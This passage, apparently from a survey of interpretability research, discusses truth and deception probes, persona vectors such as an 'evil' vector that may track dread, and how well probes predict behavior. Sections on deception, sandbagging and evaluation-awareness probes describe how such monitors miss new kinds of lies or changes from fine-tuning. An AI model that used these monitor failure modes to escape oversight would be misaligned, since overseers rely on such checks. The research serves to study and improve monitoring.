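A whole direction can have some effect even if most of its parts have none. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B that had an AUROC of 0.98. In their experiments, the model judged factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation approximately as $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active it is. The probe's score then splits into one term per feature:

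$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the features in two ways, by the size of $w \cdot d_i$ and by how strongly the gap between the "True" and "False" logits responded to a small change in $f_i$. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that mattered most to the probe were not the ones to which the answer was most sensitive.

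Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the activations and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed about 1%. But the probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own score, so an auditor who removed these features would see the deception monitor's reading change while the model kept giving almost the same answers.

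Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of the answers, so the model does use something in that direction. But the changes didn't make the model more honest. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 shared features, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to influence how readily the model answers "True", which is only part of what the label "truth" suggests.

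Ranking features by $w \cdot d_i$ is also misleading because a feature can point almost exactly along the probe and still contribute nothing if it is never active. This is easy to correct by ranking features by their actual contributions to the score, $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$. Removing 16 features chosen this way changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the top 16 by direction alone. So a probe can help researchers find the features that drive behavior if they also consider which features are active.

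### Wrong layer, wrong strength or wrong operation

When steering fails, defenders of the direction can always reply that the researcher applied it badly. Choosing the wrong layer is one plausible mistake. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa compared the logit lens with a version that first passes the activation through a small trained network. At layer 15 of 26, the version with the network identified the correct word more than 70% of the time for all five types of question, while the logit lens never did. Steering from "London" toward "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22.

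Billa distinguishes three cases. If neither the trained network nor the logit lens can read the concept at a layer, no steering method can work there. If only the trained network can, the layer contains the information, but adding a mean difference will fail. If the logit lens can read it too, adding a mean difference should work. The measurement also transfers between models, so researchers could screen concepts on a small model before steering a larger one. But the second case is hard to establish. On geography questions, the trained network was always right while Gemma answered only 60% correctly, so the network may have learned some of the answers itself. Steering toward a single word at a late layer is also close to editing the output directly. For refusal, which isn't tied to one word, steering at the middle layer worked in another model.

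The decomposition by Shafran and Geva helps with the question of strength. For a small push, the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after is about

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\alpha \times \text{capacity})^2 .$$

Substituting this into the formula for the effect gives

$$\text{effect} \approx \sqrt{2D} \times \text{responsiveness} \times \text{alignment}.$$

For a given amount of disturbance, capacity doesn't matter, because a stronger push can make up for low capacity. A stronger push can't make up for poor alignment in the same way, and it makes matters worse if alignment is negative. A null result from a single strength is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how much the output changed. In Liu's experiments, between 38% and 56% of the answers changed in the three conditions checked, so those pushes were not too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue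 that weak steering can't explain their result, because opposite pushes would still have produced opposite effects, but if both pushes were too weak, both would leave the median at zero.

The right strength also varies widely between methods. Fan and colleagues found that probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger than mean-difference vectors did in two of their three models, perhaps partly because the vectors differed in length. If they had compared the methods at equal values of $\alpha$, those probes would have appeared to have no effect.

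To avoid long searches, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a given steering strength would be too weak, successful or too strong. It compares the model's activations with and without steering over the first six tokens of a reply. For mean differences, its macro-F1 score, which weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens, and the direction of the shift in activations mattered more than its size. Trying up to 20 strengths in the order given by the classifier achieved about 98% of an exhaustive search's success rate with 11% of the generated text. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) attempts a similar prediction for sparse autoencoder features, using only geometric measurements made before any steering.

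The operation itself may also be wrong, since Park and colleagues argue that a probe must be converted before it can be used to push on a concept. Liu's study addresses this objection better than the others do. Its 29 configurations included probe vectors, mean differences, pushes at several layers at once and combinations of up to five directions. The same code steered refusal, so the intervention was working. Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to edit the activations, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

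That improvement is a reason to limit the conclusion to fixed linear steering, as Liu does, but it doesn't show that the original direction works. A network trained on examples of correct and incorrect answers can learn its own corrections, just as a large probe can learn a task from its labels. Success with a more flexible edit is therefore weaker evidence about the direction researchers started with.

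## Whether a vector means what its label says

A steering vector can work reliably and still have the wrong label. Researchers choose the label when they describe the trait they want, before they compute the vector. They then check that adding the vector produces text that fits the description. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* presents this check as the way to validate that the vectors do what the researchers think. But text that fits "evil" may also fit "gloomy" or "melodramatic", and rating the text only for evil doesn't show which of these traits the vector adds.

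### A vector for evil, or for dread

In 2026, researchers tested whether a model would describe its own steering vectors the way their labels do. They used the persona-vector procedure to get vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The evil vector passed the usual tests. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the steered replies an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100. The researchers also ran these replies through the unmodified model and projected its layer-20 activations onto the vector. The steered replies had far higher projections than normal ones, and so did replies the model had written under evil prompts.

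Next, they trained a new word on the replies to evil prompts, and its meaning was plainly evil. They trained a second word on the steered replies. The model answered many questions about this second word, and a judge model condensed the answers into one instruction, which amounted to masochistic existential dread. Even so, replies written with the second word had an evil score of 80.21, and their projection on the evil vector was over two standard deviations higher than that of the steered replies.

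The researchers then prompted the unsteered model to be dreadful but not evil. The projections stayed about as high as those of the steered replies, but the evil score fell to 18.71. The model's reply to a request for advice on becoming powerful was bleak, describing power as a "grim mirage" in an uncaring cosmos, but it recommended nothing cruel.

A vector labeled "evil" can also measure something else. Suppose the first number in an activation measures cruelty and the second measures gloom, and the "evil" vector is $(1, 1)$ because the training replies were both cruel and gloomy. A villain's monologue at $(3, 3)$ and a harmless lament at $(0, 6)$ then both have a projection of 6. Klein found the same problem in probes.

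| Label of the vector | Model's description of the word trained on steered text | Trait score when steered | Trait score under the off-target prompt | Projection under the off-target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Dread | 92.89 | 18.71 ("dreadful but not evil") | Stays high |
| Sycophancy | Warmth | 89.13 | 55.37 ("warm but not sycophantic") | Stays high |
| Hallucination | Mysticism | – | No large drop | Stays high |

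The pattern is weaker for sycophancy and partly fails for hallucination. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the sycophancy word, the model's answers included "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels". Warmth may be part of this trait, since Jain and colleagues found it to be one of three modes of sycophancy, and the judge still gave the warm replies more than half the maximum score. In the mystical replies for hallucination, the model tended to correct a false premise and then play along with it, for example by denying that John F. Kennedy met aliens and then imagining that he did. The judge counted this as hallucination, which is debatable.

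### How far the evidence for dread goes

The researchers concluded that their "evil" vector is better explained as a dread vector, which brings out evil when nothing in the prompt prevents it. But in one of their own comparisons, a prompt for text that was evil but not dreadful also produced high projections, only slightly lower than those for dread without evil. This counts against the full claim, because the vector seems to respond to both, and at most slightly more to dread.

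Projections also measure how closely the model's activations on a text align with the vector, which may differ from how adding the vector changes the model's replies. Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors are an extreme case of this difference. A more direct test would be to steer with the vector and have the judge rate the replies for dread as well as evil, then steer again while instructing the model not to be evil.

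The results are evidence about the model's own concept of evil. Qwen wrote text full of dread that an outside judge found barely evil, which it could hardly have done without distinguishing the two. By the behavioral definition that uses prompts, then, its concept of evil is narrower than the one this vector represents. This is evidence against the possibility that evil and dread are a single concept for Qwen, which the vector captures accurately. That possibility follows from the premise, which Hewitt and colleagues use to argue for inventing new words, that humans and machines have different concepts.

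Training a word could introduce bias. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had already found that a learned word's description can keep traces of the word its embedding started from. In the dread experiment, the researchers also had to write the opening of the model's answer, such as the start of a list of synonyms, because the model otherwise often treated the new word as a typo. These are reasons to doubt the exact description, but they don't explain why the word trained on prompted replies was described as evil and only the one trained on steered replies was described as dread. The use of steered replies alone doesn't explain the higher projections either. When the researchers computed a new steering vector from those replies, it produced replies that expressed the trait about as well as the original vector's but were much less coherent, and it did not reproduce the higher projections.

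Each off-target prompt was also a single detailed description, while the persona vector came from five fairly vague evil prompts. More detail could itself raise the projection, so the researchers advise against reading much into which group scored highest. The fall from 92.89 to 18.71 at a similar projection doesn't depend on that ranking, but it comes from one judge and one model with 7 billion parameters. The higher projections of text written with the learned words did generally recur across random seeds, traits and steering strengths.

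Some readers objected that the training text was already theatrical. One wrote that people who talk like the "evil" replies would seem dramatic, and that actual evil people mostly talk like everyone else, with a bit more sanctimony. Two other papers contain examples that fit this description. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a steered model continued a story about someone who finds a flaw in a system. The character seizes the chance to wreak havoc on the world at the press of a button, and the judge gave the passage 90.1 for evil. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-27B refused to adopt an evil persona until the researchers steered it. Its steered reply opened with a slow exhale and a quiet chuckle.

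If this objection is right, the vector may accurately summarize its training text, but that text was wrongly labeled evil. The usual validation is unlikely to catch this error because judge models both filter the training replies and rate the steered ones. A judge that counts villain monologues as evil will make the same mistake at both steps. A monitor built on the vector might then flag gothic poetry and miss a polite, well-reasoned plan to ruin someone. Qureshi writes in a summary of this research that persona vectors provide leverage over a behavior without explaining the model's full conception of an idea like evil.

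### Looking for the label among sparse autoencoder features

Another way to check a label is to compare the vector with directions found without using the label. A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of these directions, called features, each with a description usually based on the texts where it is most active. If a steering vector for legal contracts represents legal contracts, the feature with that description should be among its largest components.

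Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used a hypothesis test to check whether vectors mean what their labels say. It covered 950 concepts from AxBench and the security benchmark CryptoBench, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time. After correcting for multiple tests, none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

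If the autoencoder has 16,384 features, a common size, a random ranking would put the right one in the top 20 with probability $20/16{,}384$, or 0.12%. Out of 950 concepts, we would expect about one success by chance. The best observed rate corresponds to about four. A true recovery rate of even 2% would produce 19, so the test had enough data to detect a modest recovery rate.

Vectors computed by formula, such as mean differences, resembled some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behavior most and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their own concepts. Shukla concludes that a vector can steer a model toward a concept without matching how the model represents it, and proposes that researchers report both steering success and representation.

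### Whether the vectors or the features are at fault

A failed match could mean that the vector lacks the concept, that the autoencoder misreads the vector, or that the feature's description is wrong. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show how misreading happens. An autoencoder computes its feature activations as

$$f(h) = \sigma(W h + b),$$

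where $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero and $b$ is a fixed offset for each feature. Ordinary activations contain some components that are present whatever the text, and the offsets compensate for them. Suppose every activation contributes about −86 to a certain feature, and the feature's offset is +86. On ordinary text the two cancel. A mean difference subtracts one set of activations from another, which removes the −86, but the autoencoder still adds 86 and reports a very active feature.

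Mayne and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B with a vector for corrigibility. Its most active feature had a value of 95.04. When they put in a vector of all zeros instead, the same feature had a value of 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same. Scaling up the steering vector didn't help, because the missing components were still missing.

A steering vector also has to push some features down, but an autoencoder can't give a feature a negative value. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set, and the autoencoder gives these features a value of zero in the vector. A push away from one feature can also look like a push toward another that points in nearly the opposite direction. One feature active on the negative prompts had a cosine of −0.82 with a feature that was rarely active on either set, and the autoencoder's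 decomposition of the vector included the second, irrelevant feature.

These errors would lower the recovery rate in any test that passes a vector through the autoencoder's encoder, whatever the vector contains. They matter less for the finding that trained vectors are nearly perpendicular to the matching features, since a cosine doesn't involve the offsets. But that finding has another explanation, because quite different vectors can have the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports an extreme example from 2024. More than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors all made a model write code, and at most a few of them could lie close to any one "code" feature.

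Other methods of decomposing vectors have been more successful. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that skips the encoder and searches for a small set of features that add up to the vector. It found several abstract refusal features in Phi-3 Mini and interpretable features in sycophancy vectors. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a small autoencoder on differences between activations, so it learned to reconstruct inputs like steering vectors. They paired each activation from an unsafe reply with the most similar one from a safe reply, subtracted, and looked for recurring components. The vector labeled "unsafe" contained components for rejecting requests. Removing these changed the model's behavior in a targeted way, so the label had covered at least two things. *The Cylindrical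 Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats such mixtures as normal.

The features' descriptions may also be at fault. On AxBench, features chosen by their descriptions detected concepts much less well than features chosen by AUROC, so the feature labeled with a concept was often not the best one for detecting it. Even a correct description of when a feature is active may not describe what the feature does when someone adds it, a distinction that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes in its subtitle. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders and found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.3, between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered.

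More recent evidence suggests that the vectors often do match their labels. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text for a given direction, rewarding it when the original model's activations on the text pointed in that direction. A judge model then read eight such texts and picked the concept from ten candidates. For 334 mean-difference vectors built from AxBench concepts, the judge was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 19.5% when an untrained copy wrote the texts. When the judge instead read the texts that activated the vectors most in a search of 10 million tokens, it was right only 61.4% of the time, so descriptions based on that kind of search may be unreliable.

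De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested 119 vectors for persona traits, trained by gradient descent to favor statements with the trait. The judge identified 83.7% of them from the generated texts and 71.4% from a summary of the Jacobian lens's top ten words. So training a vector doesn't necessarily make it unreadable. They used a different, larger model than Shukla, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a gap between 95.8% and 0.4% on concepts from the same benchmark is hard to attribute to the vectors. For mean differences and fairly concrete concepts, the failures probably come mostly from the features, their descriptions or how they are matched.

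That doesn't show that the evil vector is labeled correctly, because the difficulty of picking from ten candidates depends on how plausible the nine wrong ones are. A judge who reads gloomy, menacing text and has to choose between evil, an interest in gardening and a preference for short answers will choose evil, even if dread would describe the text better.

### Directions that work under the wrong name

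Truth or correctness can be confused with the answer the model is about to give. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* examined models that had to judge whether arithmetic statements were correct. In three models, it found a small subspace of the activations that seemed to represent "arithmetic truth", because changing it could correct wrong judgments. But on new examples, a probe for the true answer did no better than chance within this subspace, while a probe for the model's own prediction was always right. If a model can only answer "correct" or "incorrect", reversing a wrong prediction always fixes it, so the subspace need not contain any information about arithmetic.

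*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* tests the same confusion by separating correctness from the model's preference. It trained two sets of probes to recognize correct answers, one on questions where the model preferred the correct answer and the other on questions where it preferred a wrong one. Only the first set beat ranking answers by log-probability on new questions. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, labeled by which one the model gave a higher probability, could still pick out correct answers.

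Steering showed a similar reversal in Gemma-3-4B. A fixed vector built to favor correct answers instead favored whichever answers the model already gave more probability, even when they were wrong. A researcher who tested the vector only on questions the model mostly got right would have had no reason to doubt the label.

### Tests that could prove a label wrong

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) set two requirements for a concept's representation. It should be exclusive, capturing nothing else, and complete, covering the whole concept. For a category like animals, they steer with many points sampled from the representation and check that the text is always about animals and isn't limited to mammals. The evil vector isn't exclusive, because it also captures dread. To be complete, it would have to cover polite and self-righteous cruelty as well as the theatrical kind.

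A test of exclusivity is demanding only if it includes near misses, properties so close to the target that one vector could affect both. Researchers usually check fluency and general knowledge, which are too unlike the target to be near misses. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate these general checks from checks on closely related properties, such as whether a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. Of the twelve steering methods and benchmarks they list, only two include checks on related properties. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) adds a check on context by steering toward a behavior both where it is relevant and where it isn't. A good refusal vector should increase refusals in the first case and have almost no effect in the second.

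Researchers can also compute a vector for the near miss and compare. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* did this with a vector for telling a model that an automated grader will score its work. A vector for a human grader had a cosine of about 0.8 with it, perhaps because both mostly encode the presence of some grader. For two vectors of length 1 with that cosine, removing the shared direction from one leaves a remainder of length

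$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6 .$$

Only what the remainder does can justify the label "automated". The same subtraction could be applied to the vectors for evil and dread. If the remainder still made replies cruel, the evil vector would contain something specific to evil. If it didn't, the vector might contain nothing specific to evil, or the remainder might be too weak to have an effect.

Descriptions by a model are most useful for suggesting near misses that the researcher hadn't thought of, such as "dread". To count as evidence for a label, a description should be the model's choice among close alternatives, such as evil, dread, menace and melodrama. A description also doesn't establish that the vector is the one the model being studied uses for the concept. *Dreaming Vectors* optimized vectors until an activation oracle, a model trained to put activations into words, reported a chosen concept.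 Nearly all of these vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the ordinary steering vector for the same concept. The texts of De Schamphelaere and colleagues have the advantage that anyone can run them through the original model to check that they activate the vector.

For a label that will appear on a monitor, the most relevant test is the projection on text that has the style without the trait, along with text that has the trait without the style. Suppose researchers write four kinds of replies and get these average projections on the evil vector:

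| | Gloomy style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless | 7 | 1 |

Cruelty raises the projection by 3 and gloom raises it by 6, each regardless of the other. The vector does detect cruelty, but a harmless gloomy reply scores higher than a cruel plain one. If the researchers had compared only cruel, gloomy replies with harmless, plain ones, they would have seen a difference of 9 and attributed all of it to evil.

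Such a grid should also vary the format of the text. *Causality ≠ Invariance* studied vectors that make a model perform a task it has seen in examples. For the same concept, vectors computed from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those computed from multiple-choice questions. A label that fits a vector computed from one format may therefore not fit a vector computed from another.

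## Which measurement predicts what the model does when left alone

An auditor could accept an imprecise label on a score that still predicted behavior. Steering experiments show how a model responds to an intervention, but an auditor usually needs to know what it will do without one. A measurement can succeed at one of these predictions and fail at the other. A falling barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Conversely, suppose a model's politeness depends on the first number in an activation, and this number is 5 for every ordinary prompt. Changing it would change how polite the model is, but an auditor couldn't use it to predict which replies will be rude. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness came close to this, because it worked as a steering vector but was a poor detector.

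### What a forecast has to beat

A probe may predict behavior no better than a simpler method, such as a classifier that uses only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared activation probes with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The probes predicted the model's decision only modestly better than TF-IDF before the model had reasoned about whether to intervene, but substantially better afterward. An early probe may therefore detect features of the prompt that will lead to a decision the model has not yet made.

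*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) sets a harder test for probes that predict later events in a story. A probe counts as better only if it beats two text classifiers. Both classifiers use 3,072-dimensional embeddings from a separate model, and the text they are given ends at the exact character where the probe reads its activation.

An auditor can also run the model several times and count. If a model lies in 30% of its replies to a prompt, ten samples estimate this rate with a standard error of

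$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10}} \approx 0.14 .$$

A score computed before the reply begins is the same for all ten replies, so it can't predict which of them will be lies. At best, it predicts that 30% will be. But sampling often misses rare behavior. If the model lies once in 1,000 replies, a sample of 100 will contain no lies about 90% of the time.

*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) trains a network to forecast the answer's activations from the prompt's, before the model replies. It then uses probes trained on real answers to predict behavior from that forecast. In all four groups of tests, this method predicted behavior better than a probe on the prompt's activations alone, though some of the gains were small.

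### Predicting which task a model will choose

Some of the best evidence that an internal score predicts unsteered behavior comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, in which Gilg and colleagues studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose to complete. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, fiction and harmful requests. They then fitted a utility $\mu_i$ for each task, so that tasks the model chose more often had higher utilities. In the standard model of this kind, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the chance of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is

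$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ measure how much the two utilities vary from one choice to the next. If the utilities differ by one unit of the denominator, the model picks the better-liked task 84% of the time.

A linear probe predicted these utilities from the activation at the end of the user's message, before the model had replied. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers tested the probe on a whole topic left out of training, such as coding, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on embeddings from a separate text model, to measure how much they could predict from the tasks' content. The activation probes beat it in both models, and by more on topics missing from the training data.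 However, the embedding probe was better than the activation probe at telling harmful requests from harmless ones at the end of the user's message.

Changing the model's preferences is a harder test, because the task description stays the same. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to give the model a new interest. When they compared versions for and against that interest, the matching task had the largest change in score among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

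The probe was less accurate when the model took on another persona. Gemma's utilities under an evil persona had a correlation of −0.15 with its usual ones, so assuming that its preferences hadn't changed would have been slightly worse than guessing. The predictions of a probe trained on the usual assistant had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, which accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Across 30 pairs of other personas, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the persona it was applied to, and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. A probe trained on a well-behaved assistant may therefore still mostly reflect the assistant's preferences after the model takes on another persona. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to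 0.71.

Fine-tuning caused a more serious failure. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be sadistic, and the new model picked the harmful task 78% of the time. The original probe's correlation with the new model's preferences was −0.10. A probe trained on the sadistic model reached 0.71, so the information about its preferences was still there in a different form. Offering the sadistic model a few dozen choices would have revealed the change that the original probe did not detect. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a probe from the ordinary model did better for all eleven fine-tuned characters than assuming that preferences had not changed, although the researchers chose the best layer for each character separately.

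Steering along a preference direction moved Gemma's choices almost from one extreme to the other. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's usual choices better than Gemma's. Steering success was therefore a poor guide to which probe predicted choices better.

### Forecasting traits with persona vectors

A researcher can also use the projection on a persona vector to predict the model's behavior, provided they compute it on the prompt, before the model replies. If they compute it on the reply, they are measuring text that a judge could already read.

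Karny and colleagues computed scores from system prompts, so that people designing a chatbot could see its likely personality in advance. Another model had been told to write the prompts to express a trait at a level from 1 to 5, and the scores rose roughly linearly with that level. This shows that the vectors track what a system prompt asks for, which a person could learn by reading the prompt. The regression didn't compare the scores with how the chatbot then behaved.

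Fine-tuning is a more promising use, because an auditor often can't tell from the training data how a model's character will change. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. In a related example, training a model only to delete files by force moved it along the "evil" vector and produced malicious answers to general questions. The proposed explanation is that such training can add nearly the same vector $b$ to every activation. If $b = \alpha v$, where $v$ is the persona vector, then the projection of every activation changes by

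$$(h + \alpha v)\cdot v - h \cdot v = \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2,$$

and the fine-tuned model behaves exactly as if someone were steering it. A shift of this kind would be easy to detect with a vector from the original model. The failure in the sadistic Qwen suggests that fine-tuning can also change which directions carry a preference, and the old vector might then miss the change. The dread experiment adds another doubt, since a large shift along the "evil" vector could mean that the model has become gloomier.

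*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how several kinds of training shifted trait projections. Fine-tuning on human replies moved the projections 2.4 standard deviations toward "impolite" and 2.1 toward "apathetic", while two other training methods moved them by no more than about 0.3 on any trait. But these numbers come from feeding each trained model's replies to the original model. They measure replies that already existed, so the natural baseline is a judge model reading the same replies.

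### Asking the model to rate itself

The easiest way to measure a model's state is to ask the model to rate it. In *Don't Ask* (2026), Martorell and Bianchi compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They took the expected value of the answer as the rating, so if the digits 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the rating is 7.1.

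The rating was only weakly related to the probe's score on the reply just before the question. The association was positive and significant in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, and in these the probe's score accounted for an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. Over the ten turns, the scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. At the token where the model was about to answer the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and the probe's score accounted for 13.6% of the variance in these.

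Asking the model to rate its feelings seems to change the probe's score. Martorell and Bianchi compared the score at the start of the model's answer with the score at the start of the next reply in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. The two differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply changed the score by as much, so the change doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

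Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, which suggests that the models use something along these directions to produce a rating. But the rating reveals little about the preceding reply, so this is another case where steering works despite poor passive prediction. The rating was also unspecific. It was more strongly associated with the probe for its own concept than with any of the other three probes in only nine combinations, and a model's rating of itself was nearly as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant".

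These results are a reason not to use ratings in place of activations. They don't show that the probes predict later behavior better, because the experiments didn't test either measurement against what the model did next. Martorell and Bianchi did check that the probes gave higher scores to replies written under an instruction to sound happy, interested and so on, so the probes at least measure expressed mood. The study used one wording for each question and compressed versions of all eight models.

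### A probe against the model's own uncertainty

When a model is about to answer a factual question, the spread of its next-token probabilities already indicates how sure it is. The usual measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v) .$$

The entropy of the first-token distribution is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely and 0.33 nats when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Computing it requires no training and no access to the activations.

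Sadeghi and Becker also compared this entropy with a probe in the experiment where they steered models toward "unknown". They asked three models 4,000 questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and collected the most likely answer and five random samples for each question. They trained the probe to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether any of the six answers would be correct.

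One test was to separate questions the model answered wrongly but with at least one correct sample from those it answered wrongly with no correct sample. The probe outperformed entropy in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, and its AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.64. When Sadeghi and Becker included questions on which the model abstained, the probe outperformed entropy in all three models, by 0.09 to 0.37, probably because a model can give high probability to the first token of "I don't know", which makes entropy low even though no correct answer follows. Abstentions also made up 68% to 92% of the probe's "no correct answer" examples, so the probe may mostly have learned to predict abstention.

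Another test was to separate uncertain errors, where the samples mostly disagreed with the model's main answer, from confident ones, where they mostly repeated it. The entropy had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 and the probe 0.59 to 0.71. The difference was significant in Llama and Gemma, and combining the two scores did not significantly improve on the entropy in any model. The test favored the entropy because the labels describe how spread out the model's answers are. The baseline still matters, because the probe flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones in every model, and without the entropy for comparison this would have looked like a success for reading activations.

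Sadeghi and Becker used each score to choose the questions on which to steer the model toward "I don't know". The probe met their preset standard only in Qwen, and the entropy met it only in Llama.

### Lies and tests that differ from the training data

Auditors will mostly use a probe in situations that nobody had in mind when training it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and applied it to three other tasks.

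| New task | Probe trained on role-play (AUROC) | Probe trained on the new task (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained the necessary information, but the role-play probe used the wrong part of it. Yoo and Skapars split the role-play activations into the 100 directions along which they varied most. A probe limited to about 15 of these directions reached 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, but choosing them required labeled examples of the new task. When a judge model chose the directions from descriptions alone, the probe reached 0.881 and 0.662. Without labels, then, the method worked well for the reports but helped only slightly with sandbagging, the hidden behavior for which an auditor is least likely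 to have labels. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tests a similar method using directions computed from honest and deceptive personas, which helped for most pairs of training and test sets.

The problem also appears in a larger model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five ordinary kinds also worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds, so it would have done better with its sign reversed. Probes for ordinary truth and for sycophancy transferred to each other much better in base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants. An auditor who validates a probe on one version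 of a model should therefore test it again after further training.

For a probe that detects lies, a new topic is a much weaker test than a new kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one topic (geography, science or history), and the probe detected lies about the other two perfectly. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template.

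Probes for evaluation awareness have the same weakness. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), six probes scored between 0.64 and 0.83. The probe chosen for further experiments scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based only on prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The paper presents this as evidence that the probe had learned more than surface features.

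*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a stronger control. Devbunova trained a probe to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests of similar length, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these reformatted requests as evaluations. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal academic tone, without changing the layout, had almost no effect. After Devbunova retrained the probe on data that balanced format against purpose, it classified 7.2% of the reformatted requests as evaluations. However, the retrained probe was tested on examples from the same four collections it was trained on, so it might have learned to recognize the collections. Even a perfect probe of this kind wouldn't show whether the model behaves differently in tests, so an auditor would have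 to compare its behavior in tests and in ordinary use.

### Choosing a measurement

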